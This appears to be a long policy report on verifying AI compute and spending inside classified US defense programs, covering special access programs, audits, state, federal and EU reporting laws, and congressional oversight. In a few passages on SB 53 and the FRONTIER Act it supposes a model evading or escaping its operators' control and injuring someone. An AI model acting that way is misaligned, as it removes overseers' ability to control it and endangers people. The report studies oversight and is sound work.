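# Can computing power and AI spending be verified inside classified defense programs?

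## What there is to verify, and for whom

Proposals to govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depend on measurement. Governments would count the specialized chips that train AI models, developers would report their largest training runs to an authority, and auditors would examine the finished systems. Most of these proposals are designed for commercial companies. But the United States military buys the same sort of chips and does some of its work in programs whose details, and occasionally whose existence, are secret. It is unclear whether the same checks would work in those programs.

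The US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, wants $29.5 billion in fiscal 2027 for hardened, high-security data centers and AI supercomputers, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. It has also just failed its ninth financial audit in a row, as The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026). The failed audits show that the ordinary records a verifier would start from are unreliable in places, though not that anyone has hidden a data center. Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can check the records' accuracy.

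### Classification and special access programs

Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), on which DoD bases the rules for its most secret programs, sets three levels of classification. US officials mark information Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. They must be able to identify or describe that damage. To see a file, a reader needs both a clearance at the right level and a work reason to see it, which officials call need-to-know.

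The order bars officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, so they cannot lawfully use secrecy to hide bad bookkeeping, though only someone with access could notice it. Officials may, however, classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together the facts reveal something sensitive that they do not reveal separately. For example, a purchase order for fifty servers might be public, but the total of all such orders might well be Secret because it would reveal the size of a military AI cluster. This provision could also cover a complete inventory of chips.

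A special access program (SAP) is a classified program with access limits stricter than its classification level normally requires. Obama's order lets a few senior officials create one when a statute requires it, or when they find that the threat to the information is exceptional and the normal access rules would not protect it. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) wrote in 2013 that the extra measures can include special eligibility reviews, polygraph tests and cover.

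The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) defines types of special access programs (SAPs) by how much outsiders may know about them. DoD admits that an acknowledged SAP exists but keeps its technologies and methods secret. The existence of an unacknowledged SAP is itself secret. A waived SAP is an unacknowledged SAP that the Secretary of Defense has exempted from normal reporting to Congress, so only a few committee leaders and senior staff hear of it.

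DoD has run large, troubled projects behind these barriers. FAS cited the A-12 naval aircraft, a multibillion-dollar failure, and Timber Wind, a nuclear-powered rocket for missile defense that was once an unacknowledged SAP. Both led to inspector general audits. FAS thought that by 2013 DoD managed its SAPs in a more standardized way, but found it "impossible to say" whether the programs had become more successful.

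A secret AI data center does not have to be a SAP. It could hold ordinary Secret or Top Secret work, which a fairly wide circle of cleared people could in principle inspect. Unacknowledged and waived programs are the hard cases to verify, because an inspector may not know they exist.

### Compute

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, usually measured in arithmetic operations, or FLOPs. Most of it comes from accelerators, which are chips specialized for AI work, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centers. Training produces a model, and inference runs the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. The same chips can often do both. Reporting rules typically require developers to tell an authority about models that exceed a compute threshold, often 10^26 operations.

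Compute attracts regulators because it is physical. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, gives the standard argument. Advanced AI needs enormous amounts of compute, and the amount used to train the leading models had roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Clusters of that size sit in large facilities, which makes them easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Chips can't be copied like files, and their memory and operations per second can be measured. Supply is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

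The physical evidence carries over to a secret program, since a classified cluster draws as much power and takes up as much floor space as a commercial one. But the easier kinds of counting depend on the owner's cooperation, which a secret program does not offer. An outsider who spots a large building on a military base cannot tell from that alone what is inside. The chips are also unlikely to be all in one place. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) describes the department's current GPU clusters as fragmented, disconnected and bought ad hoc.

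### Financial, performance and AI audits

The word "audit" covers at least three activities in this debate, and much confusion follows from treating them as one.

A financial audit tests whether an organization's financial statements are reliable. DoD produces four statements, which its Office of Inspector General describes in *DoW Financial Statement Audit*. The balance sheet shows what the department owns and owes on September 30, and the others cover its net costs, the changes in its net position and its use of the budget authority that Congress gave it. Auditors examine only a sample of the transactions behind each line and then give an opinion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). A clean opinion means the auditor found that the statements present the finances fairly in all material respects, without errors big enough to change a reader's decisions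 or conclusions. In a disclaimer of opinion, the auditor declines to give a view, for instance because the department's systems could not supply enough evidence. A clean opinion provides reasonable assurance, not a guarantee, and an audit can miss fraud.

A performance audit examines whether managers have met their responsibilities efficiently and effectively. The accounting firm MGO, in *Why the Yellow Book Is Really Gold*, contrasts this with the reliability of what managers report. For a data center, a performance auditor might ask whether DoD needed so many accelerators, or whether half of them sat idle. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), sets rules for both kinds of audit in its *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book.

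An audit of an AI system examines what the model can do, what it tends to do, and whether its developer ran the safety tests it claims to have run, none of which a clean financial audit would establish. The tools for auditing AI systems are weaker. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks outsiders could check compliance with testing procedures now or in the near future, but it judges current techniques for understanding the inner workings of advanced models inadequate for reliable verification by other parties.

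Anyone counting chips will need the distinction financial auditors make between existence and completeness. A test of existence checks that the chips recorded in the inventory are really there, so the auditor takes a serial number from the inventory and looks for that chip in the hall. A test of completeness checks that the chips that are there have been recorded, so the auditor picks a chip in the hall and looks for it in the inventory. Existence is easier to test because the auditor can use the inventory to locate the chips, while testing completeness requires searching places the inventory may not list.

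DoD has had trouble keeping complete records of its property and transactions. In its account of the first department-wide audit, which covered fiscal 2018, the DoD Office of Inspector General listed weak controls over the completeness of property records and incomplete "universes" of transactions. A universe is the full list from which an auditor draws a sample, so an item missing from it can never be sampled. More recently, according to the Congressional Research Service, Navy audits found $4.3 billion in equipment and supplies that nobody had been tracking. The audits succeeded in finding these items, but they also show how much can go untracked without any intent to hide it. To find untracked equipment in an unacknowledged SAP, an auditor would first have to know that the program exists and then gain access to it.

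### Four claims

Arguments over whether military AI is verifiable tend to run four claims together:

1. DoD spent the money as it reported.
2. The chips exist, and the count includes all of them.
3. The chips ran what their operators declared.
4. The AI system behaves as its requirements demand.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. Suppose DoD pays a contractor $1 billion for computing services and records the payment correctly. The ledger still may not show how many accelerators the contractor installed, since equipment that a contractor owns may never be listed as DoD property. Even if an inspector counted every chip, the count would not show what the chips are used for, because a hall of accelerators running a finished model for supply clerks can look much like one training a new model for cyberattack. An accurate record of the training run would show its size and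 perhaps its data, but not whether the resulting model obeys its operators or does something dangerous under pressure.

Each claim can also fail without the others failing, so the nine failed audits matter more for some claims than for others. An inspector can count accelerators in a room even if the department's property ledger is unreliable, and a test team can learn a good deal about a model without knowing what it cost. A disclaimer of opinion therefore makes the spending claim hard to support and removes a useful cross-check on the inventory, but it has little bearing on the other two claims.

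The UN Scientific Advisory Board's list of what outsiders might verify about AI includes the number of chips and their energy use, where AI systems operate, the data and training practices, whether systems follow declared protocols, and whether a particular industry is using them. The list omits spending, but spending is still worth following in a secret program because government auditors are already responsible for tracking it, and a large purchase that leaves no other public trace must still be paid for from some budget.

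### The possible verifiers

The board defines verification in general terms as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. What can be verified therefore depends partly on who is verifying, since possible verifiers differ widely in what they are allowed to see.

Cleared auditors inside government are best placed to verify computing power and AI spending in classified programs. The Department of Defense (DoD) requires the officials who oversee special access programs (SAPs) to maintain dedicated staff for security, audit, compliance and cybersecurity. These staff have access, but they work for the organization they check. An inspector general is more independent, and Government Accountability Office (GAO) staff are more independent still. DoD can grant GAO staff access to SAPs for specific projects. Once they have access, any of these auditors can compare invoices with the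 installed equipment.

Congress controls the money and can demand explanations, but it mostly sees what DoD brings to it, and it has much less access to waived programs.

A civilian AI regulator, by contrast, would have technical skill but no automatic access. Under the same DoD rules, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense must approve any disclosure of SAP information to another US agency, unless one of them has delegated the decision. Unless Congress or the president changed that, the regulator would need permission from the department it meant to inspect.

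Foreign treaty partners and the public have the least access. DoD shares SAP information abroad, but the policy favors governments whose capabilities and operations complement American ones. Here too, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary must approve the sharing, and the foreign government must normally have a general security agreement with the United States and must accept DoD's security standards for SAPs. These terms suit allies, but a treaty to limit military AI would presumably have to include rivals, who would want proof that does not depend on American goodwill. The public has no access and must rely on unclassified documents and the word of people who have seen more.

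The same evidence can therefore be strong for one verifier and nearly worthless for another. If an inspector general certified that a secret site held exactly 20,000 accelerators, a congressional committee might reasonably accept it, but a rival government would see one part of the US government vouching for another. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects verification between rivals to need hardware that detects tampering, and joint inspection of that hardware for secret "backdoors". It also warns that even basic facts, such as a data center's location or capacity, can reveal strategic information. A cleared American auditor can handle these facts inside the security system, while a foreign inspector would take them back to another government.

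### A hypothetical data center

It helps to have a definite target against which to test each method. Imagine a secret DoD data center with the following properties.

| Property | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Accelerators | 20,000 |
| Total cost, including building and equipment | $1 billion |
| Power draw | 30 megawatts |
| Peak speed of each accelerator | 10^15 operations per second |
| Share of peak speed achieved in practice | 40% |

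The last figure allows for the time that chips spend waiting for data from memory or from one another. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and by that share gives the useful output of the site:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 operations per second.

At that rate, a training run that used the whole site would reach 10^26 operations in about 145 days. The site would cost $50,000 and draw 1.5 kilowatts per accelerator, including the building, cooling and networking. At these prices, the $29.5 billion request would pay for 29 such sites.

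These assumptions are round numbers and don't describe a real facility. The newest chips are faster, which makes verification harder in one respect. If the accelerators were twice as fast, 10,000 could do the same work, so the verifier would have half as many to find.

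## Which reporting rules reach a classified program

No American AI law now in force would require anyone to report the hypothetical data center because of its computing power. The existing laws apply to companies that train large models. They use compute to determine which companies have duties, but don't require anyone to report how many chips they own. These laws cover a secret program mainly through its contractors. How much they cover depends on the compute threshold, who must report, and any exemption for national security.

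### The federal rule that Trump revoked

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, came closest to creating a federal register of compute. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies had to tell the Department of Commerce about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of safety tests and how they protected the models' weights (the numbers adjusted during training). The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

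The order also required any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. A cluster was large if its machines sat in one data center, were connected by a fast network, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. The hypothetical site's 20,000 accelerators have a combined peak of 2 × 10^19 operations per second, a fifth of the threshold, although they could finish a 10^26-operation training run in under five months.

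Biden left the governance of military AI to a separate memorandum. Commerce proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finished it when Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

### California, New York and the European Union

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations (*California SB 53*, legal archive AGORA, 2025). The count includes the developer's later fine-tuning and other modifications. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025 (*California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, law firm Morrison Foerster, 2025), and it took effect in January 2026.

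A developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, with the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and send the office regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Developers don't have to disclose in any of these documents how much compute they used or where their chips are.

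SB 53 makes room for national security in several places:

- Developers may redact published documents to protect it. They must describe and justify the redaction as far as the secret permits, and keep the full version for five years.
- The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from "lawful activity of the federal government."
- The law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal entity.

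The exclusion for federal activity removes a kind of risk from the developer's assessment, but does not exempt the developer or the model. For example, a company need not assess the deaths that a lawful military strike might cause with its model's help, but it would still have to consider whether the model could escape its control. The contract clause could be much broader, because DoD and the developer write the contract.

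New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law, with the same 10^26 threshold but a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the main definitions in both laws count only catastrophes that arise from a single incident and apply a revenue test only to large developers.

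The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold and a wider military exclusion. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold. Developers must also document the compute they used and give the record to the Commission's AI Office on request, which neither state law requires. But the act does not apply to AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. It does cover any later use of such a system for civilian work.

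### The federal proposals of late 2026

Congress has passed no general law requiring AI developers to report large training runs. In June 2026, Roll Call reported that Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (the most advanced ones). The government has since become more demanding. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release, and reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

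The FRONTIER Act is the bill with the longest public history. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July with Representative Lori Trahan and others, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to committee on July 23. Trahan has since released a revised version without Obernolte's formal support. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows how its drafters first tried to reconcile public reporting with secret customers.

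That text uses the 10^26 threshold and adds duties as companies grow. All developers above the threshold must publish transparency reports. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also register with Commerce and pay for a yearly compliance audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must hire a licensed independent verification organization to assess how they manage catastrophic risk.

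A developer that supplies a model under security or national security confidentiality may postpone publishing its transparency report if it sends the report to an Under Secretary of Commerce by the time it delivers the model. If it redacts a published document, it must give the Under Secretary the unredacted version. In California, by contrast, the developer keeps the unredacted version and the state may never see it.

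The July bill would also have let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, no other federal official could have restricted a model on those grounds. The bill would have barred states from imposing new transparency and auditing duties like those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, and neither do the two competing bills.

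Senator Adam Schiff announced the rival MONITOR Act on December 3, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the rival SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. MONITOR would require developers to obtain a license before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, even internal. MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act rely on independent organizations for testing instead.

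The SAFE draft has one provision that could bring compute under supervision. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require companies to set limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs used to develop frontier models. Compute is an obvious input. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the Secretary of Commerce would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately.

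Hashim and colleagues compare the three bills' licensing, testing and liability provisions, but not their compute thresholds or national security exemptions. For a secret program, these limits on a bill's scope could matter more than how strict its tests and inspections are, because a bill that covers only commercial developers doesn't apply to a department that trains a model for its own use.

The five texts with known thresholds compare as follows.

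| Rule | Compute threshold | Who reports | National security | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; clusters of 10^20 operations per second | Companies; any organization with a large cluster | Left military AI to a separate memorandum | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Developers | Redactions; gives way to conflicting federal contracts | In force |
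| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Developers | Largely follows California | Takes effect January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Developers that put models on the EU market | Excludes exclusively military and national security systems | In force |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | 10^26 | Developers in interstate or foreign commerce | Delayed publication, with a report to Commerce | Not enacted; Trahan has proposed a revision |

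### The government's rules for itself

The rules for federal agencies ask mostly about uses of AI, and seldom about the compute behind them.

Biden issued the memorandum on military and intelligence AI in October 2024. An accompanying framework banned some uses and required extra safeguards for others that it called high-impact. Agencies had to make a yearly inventory of their high-impact uses, including any operating under a waiver, and report it to the president's national security adviser. This is the nearest thing to a reporting duty for a classified AI program, but the inventory only goes to another part of the executive branch. The memorandum's future is also uncertain, because a president can withdraw it without a vote in Congress. Trump's order revoking Executive Order 14110 required the national security adviser to review every Biden-era national security memorandum and recommend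 which to rescind.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the president, runs a more public inventory. Under its April 2025 guidance, M-25-21, agencies publish yearly lists of how they use AI. The guidance does not cover AI that is part of a national security system. Federal law defines that term to include systems for intelligence, military command and weapons, as well as any system that agencies must keep classified at all times. Payroll and other routine business software counts only if it is classified. A classified AI cluster is therefore outside OMB's inventory, even if it only drafts supply orders.

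Congress has used the yearly defense authorization acts to add duties. The fiscal 2026 act, which became law in December 2025, told DoD to set up a team to develop a common way of assessing the AI models it uses, and a steering committee to consider more advanced systems, including artificial general intelligence. It also called for security requirements for AI that DoD buys. These provisions apply inside the department, where state law and commercial regulation cannot, but none requires anyone to report a training run above a certain size. Congress had not finished the fiscal 2027 act by early December 2026. *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, 2026) reported that lawmakers were then considering stricter chip export controls for that act. Export controls cover chips leaving the country, so they would not require DoD to disclose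 the chips it uses itself.

### Three cases

Suppose a large Californian company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations on its own chips, sells it to the public, and later licenses it to DoD for a classified network. Most of the rules apply. The company must publish its risk plan and a transparency report at the public launch. If the model is on the European market, the company must also notify the European Commission, even if DoD is a customer. Licensing the model to DoD requires a new report in California only if DoD receives a new or substantially modified model.

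A sale to DoD alone still counts as deployment under SB 53, because DoD is a third party. The law exempts supplying a model mainly so that the recipient can develop or evaluate it, so a long trial period could delay the report. The company could also redact the report or rely on a contract that forbids reporting. The July FRONTIER text would have let the company delay publication but not the report to Commerce.

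Even if the company complied fully, regulators would learn about the model but almost nothing about how the military uses it. If the 20,000 accelerators in the hypothetical data center only ran this purchased model, they could be missing from every report the company filed.

If the company's engineers train the model further on classified intelligence in a secure government building, SB 53 still applies. The law covers whoever trained the model, regardless of who owns the machines or the data, and the operations from the company's earlier training count toward the total. But a contractor that adds 10^24 operations to another company's model probably falls outside the law, even if the result is more dangerous than the original, because California defines a frontier developer by the compute that developer has used or intends to use.

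The company in the secure building would remain a regulated developer, but it might be unable to tell the regulator much. If the model escaped its operators' control and injured someone, SB 53 would require the company to report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The company could not lawfully include classified details in that report, and federal law overrides the state law where they conflict. A Commerce official is easier to clear for access to classified information than the staff of a state emergency office. But if the work belonged to a special access program (SAP), DoD's leaders would still have to approve the disclosure.

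The July FRONTIER text treated auditors and verifiers differently in such cases. A developer could restrict its yearly compliance auditor to protect national security. For the independent verification organization, the U.S. House of Representatives text allowed restrictions to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, but did not mention national security. It also required the organization to describe any serious limit on its access. A verifier denied access to a classified project would therefore have had to tell Commerce that it could not see everything, which is useful information but awkward if the project's existence is secret.

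In the last case, DoD trains a model with its own staff on its own chips, and the company rules largely stop applying. A state generally cannot regulate the federal government's own operations unless Congress allows it. EU rules exclude systems that are exclusively military, and a model that never leaves an American base is not on the European market anyway. The July FRONTIER text covered entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" and models made available or used in such commerce, which would probably leave out a model that DoD built and used internally. Its higher tiers also depended on revenue, whereas DoD is funded by Congress.

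That leaves the government's internal rules. The 2024 framework's inventory covers high-impact uses, so even a complete and truthful inventory could omit a large training run that has not yet produced a system in use.

Contractors do much of DoD's technical work, so these last two cases may be hard to tell apart. SB 53 covers a person who "trained, or initiated the training of" a large model. If DoD officers order a run and a contractor's engineers carry it out, the contractor arguably still has duties under the law. A program manager who wanted to avoid the question could give the contractor only part of the work, or use the contract to limit what the contractor may report.

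### Why a compute threshold can miss capable models

Even where a reporting law applies, the most capable models may fall below its threshold. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier. On these figures, a law that defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations would leave out some of the world's best models.

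The cause is algorithmic progress, as developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. If that rate held, a capability that took 10^26 operations to train would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years, which is below the European threshold too. The facility could also shrink, since after one year about 3,300 of the hypothetical site's accelerators could do what had needed all 20,000.

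A training threshold also does not count the compute a model uses after training. An operator can often get better results by letting a model work longer on a problem or by running many copies together, and neither adds to the total that SB 53 measures. A classified program could gain a great deal of capability by buying a model and running it on a very large cluster, without training anything.

Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high. Anthropic sells its models openly, so outsiders can test them as often as they like. If they still misjudge the training compute, they are unlikely to check thresholds more reliably for a classified program, where they can't use the model or enter the building.

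Legislators could lower the threshold, but a much lower one would cover many ordinary models and produce more reports than a regulator could usefully read. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, and to prefer definitions that parties other than the developer can verify. By contrast, the July FRONTIER text required the Under Secretary to consider gains in algorithmic efficiency but allowed only increases to the threshold. If the same amount of compute produces more capable models each year, raising the threshold would leave increasingly capable models below it.

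Compute is still somewhat useful as a trigger for reporting because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. For a classified program, a better rule might combine a compute threshold with tests of the finished model's abilities, and apply to purchased and adapted models as well as new ones. The rule would need evaluators with security clearances, and most of the company rules don't provide them.

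### Arguments over the exemptions

Supporters of exemptions reasonably point out that a regulator collecting compute figures for every military program would hold a list that foreign spies would badly want, and that state offices are poorly equipped to guard it. They also object on grounds of authority. The EU AI Act's preamble justifies the Act's exclusion partly by citing member states' responsibility for national security, and calls international law the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. In the United States, DoD already answers to inspectors general and congressional committees, and a civilian official with power to halt a military system could interfere with the chain of command during a crisis.

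Opponents of an exemption can reply that the dangers these laws describe do not depend on who owns the model. SB 53 and the July FRONTIER text both list a model evading its developer's or user's control as a catastrophic risk, and a model in a military facility might do so with access to more dangerous equipment. An exemption would also give a company that disliked a reporting duty a reason to place its most sensitive development under a defense contract, particularly if the contract could override state law.

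The need for secrecy is a strong reason to limit who reads a report, but a much weaker reason not to require one. The July FRONTIER text already let a developer withhold a document from the public while sending it to a federal official. Congress could extend that approach to models that DoD trains for itself and have a cleared office outside the program receive the reports. The objection about command is harder to answer, because an office that can stop a military system would have a kind of authority that receiving reports does not give it. But an office could have the right to receive reports without having that authority.

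Rival governments would get little from such an arrangement, since they could not check the reports. A reporting duty alone also would not reveal a program that its managers failed to report. To find one, the office would need its own list of programs to compare with the reports.

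## Getting a complete list of programs

DoD already sends Congress a list of its special access programs (SAPs) every year. The list is a natural starting point for a verifier, but it leaves out much of the department's secret work and was not designed to find computers.

### The yearly reports to Congress

DoD's duty to report comes from 10 U.S.C. 119, the U.S. Code's *Special access programs* section. By March 1 each year, the Secretary of Defense must tell the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses how much the next budget requests for SAPs in total. For each program in that budget, the Secretary must also give:

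- a brief description and the major milestones
- the actual cost in every past year
- the estimated total cost
- estimates for the current year, the budget year and the four years after that.

If the hypothetical data center were a SAP of its own, its $1 billion cost should appear in these estimates before the chips arrived.

A second report, due by February 1, covers new SAPs. DoD must justify each one, estimate its total cost and identify existing programs with similar technology or missions. A reader who knew of one secret AI program could use those comparisons to find others.

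DoD may not start a SAP until 30 days after notifying the committees. The law does not require the committees to approve the program or specify what the notice must contain. DoD must also normally give the committees 14 days' notice before changing a program's classification or making classified information about the program public.

Under the waiver in subsection (e), the Secretary may leave information out of these reports, case by case, if including it would harm national security. The Secretary must still give that information, and the reason for the waiver, to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. The waiver does not mention the 30-day wait, so the text still appears to require notice to the committees before a waived program starts. Because of the waiver, a verifier who has only the March report may not have the whole list, even if DoD follows the law exactly.

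Section 119 does not require DoD to report the number of chips, the compute used or whether a program involves AI. DoD also reports by program rather than by facility. If ten SAPs shared the hypothetical data center, DoD might divide the cost among them at $100 million each, or pay for the building from an ordinary computing budget. A reader of the reports could then know about all ten programs without learning that the data center existed. If the center did only ordinary Secret or Top Secret work, section 119 would not cover it.

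The committees might be able to get the missing figures without a new law. The 2024 Department of Defense instruction on managing SAPs says DoD will send the committees any additional materials they request within their jurisdiction. They could ask for a yearly annex that lists each program's accelerators, where those accelerators are, and the program's largest training run.

### Secret programs in other agencies

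A secret AI project might also belong to another part of the government. *Reports Relating to Certain Special Access Programs and Similar Programs* (50 U.S.C. 3348) requires much the same reports from most other agencies that run SAPs. It excludes DoD, the intelligence agencies and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Those bodies report under other laws.

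*Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*, 50 U.S.C. 3348a, is meant to cover programs that other laws don't. It applies to SAPs and "any similar sensitive program" elsewhere in the government, including one that the president orders.

| Law | Whose programs | Who receives the reports | Waiver | Before a program starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 119 | DoD | Defense committees | Yes, but committee leaders get the details | Notice and 30 days |
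| 50 U.S.C. 3348 | Most other agencies with SAPs | Congressional leadership and the relevant committees | Yes, but the same recipients get the details | Notice and 30 days |
| 50 U.S.C. 3348a | Any remaining part of the government | The four party leaders in Congress | None | Notice and 30 days, plus a briefing before any spending |

The catch-all, section 3348a, is stricter than section 119, the law for DoD, because it has no waiver and applies even if nobody calls the program a SAP. But section 3348a excludes DoD, so it would not cover an AI project that DoD protected with unusual access limits but never formally made a SAP. DoD could argue that section 119 did not cover the project either.

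Projects that cross agency boundaries are harder to list. Intelligence agencies have their own compartments, called controlled access programs, and DoD can use one of its SAPs to protect a capability it shares with them. A verifier would need the lists of both kinds of program to avoid missing a shared data center or counting it twice.

### DoD's early record

Congress passed section 119 in December 1987. According to the Congressional Research Service (1989), the same act required DoD to submit regular acquisition reports on three secret weapons, including the Advanced Tactical Aircraft. That aircraft became the A-12, which still failed. Reporting a program to Congress therefore did not guarantee that anyone would fix it.

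GAO's *Special Access Programs* (1988), published less than six months after the law passed, found that DoD could not determine how many SAPs existed. DoD had no clear definition of a SAP and no central office that knew about all of them. DoD said it kept no complete list because of security concerns. Without such a list, DoD's own leaders could not know whether their reports to Congress were complete.

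In *Special Access Programs*, a follow-up review for GAO, Phillips and Sapp (1989) examined about 30 SAPs that developed or bought equipment. They found that oversight had increased, with eight audit and inspection agencies reviewing such programs, up from two in 1978. But the Air Force and Navy did not routinely tell the responsible Pentagon official when these programs started or ended, although DoD rules required it. A central list would therefore have missed some new programs and kept some that had ended.

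The two services also used "carve-out" contracts, under which the Defense Investigative Service, an agency outside the programs, no longer inspected security at contractors' sites or saw their work. The number of these contracts grew from 63 in 1971 to 1,061 in 1987.

DoD agreed to tell its organizations to follow the rules, but it did not think officials needed to report promptly corrected breaches to the Secretary each year. GAO replied that occasional reports were not enough because the services had failed to report for so long. By the time GAO published *Defense Acquisition* (1992), DoD had further centralized its oversight under pressure from Congress and others.

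### How DoD lists its programs now

DoD now has the central office it lacked in 1988. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) puts the Special Access Program Central Office under a director who reports to the Deputy Secretary. DoD issued this directive in September 2024 along with the instruction on managing special access programs (SAPs). GAO still cited this version of the directive in June 2026, but DoD may have changed the instruction, so a verifier should confirm the current text of both.

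DoD arranges its SAPs as a tree. Broad umbrellas at the top contain compartments, which can contain sub-compartments. An umbrella for autonomous weapons, for example, might have a compartment for aircraft and, below it, a sub-compartment for a model that plans their routes. DoD counts each of these as a separate SAP, even if it exists only to organize the ones below it. One SAP can also protect several similar projects, so a verifier cannot work out how many projects there are from the number of SAPs.

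A new secret AI project would normally enter the tree in the following way:

1. The sponsoring organization asks the central office to create a project. The office gives it a number and places it under a temporary umbrella, unless the director approves an exception.
2. Within 45 days, the sponsor submits a plan that describes in plain language what needs protection, explains why normal security is not enough and proposes a place in the tree.
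3. A working group of SAP officials reviews the plan. The project can join an existing SAP, become a new one or end. If nobody decides within 210 days, it moves to termination unless it has a waiver.

DoD wants new umbrellas and compartments to be rare, and tells its organizations to put new work into existing SAPs where possible. This could weaken the requirement to give Congress 30 days' notice. Section 119 applies this requirement to any SAP, but DoD's instruction repeats it only for new umbrellas. The instruction separately directs the central office to notify the defense committees of changes to the information that SAPs protect, but sets no deadline. A large AI project that joined an existing SAP might therefore start before Congress heard about it, and appear in the next March report only as a higher cost for an existing program.

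Each SAP's oversight authority is either one of four under secretaries or the director of the central office. Organizations that use the SAP's protection manage it through their own senior officials, called cognizant authorities. A person who holds both roles for the same program must coordinate oversight with the other oversight authorities.

The oversight authorities review all SAPs each year and recommend whether they still need special protection. A committee chaired by the Deputy Secretary then considers the results and checks whether each waived program still needs its waiver. This review can remove programs that no longer belong on the list, but it does little to test whether the list is complete, because it starts from the list itself.

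The central office also keeps what DoD calls a "single, authoritative repository." The directive requires it to cover only who has access to SAPs and which facilities may handle SAP material. A verifier looking for chips would have to match those records with budget, contract and equipment records kept elsewhere.

### DoD's attempt to list its AI work

In December 2020, Congress gave the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then DoD's main AI office, 120 days to inventory all the department's AI activities. The inventory had to include their budget lines, planned funding and outside partners.

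The center delivered a first version of the inventory in April 2021. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that the inventory left out all classified activities, as well as work paid for from operations and maintenance accounts, which cover running costs. The center said that the budget documents for this work were not yet fully machine-readable, so by its account the obstacle was the format of the records rather than a decision to withhold them from the inventory's readers. It could not estimate how many activities were missing.

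The inventory contained 685 budget accounts with some AI work. Only 135 of these had appeared in DoD's information technology budget for fiscal 2021, so a better search found about five times as many. Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022) listed 215 projects for the Navy, 80 for the Air Force, 33 for the Marine Corps and about 125 for other defense organizations, which leaves roughly 230 for the Army. It is hard to tell from these figures where the compute was, because a small study and a large computing cluster could each count as one project.

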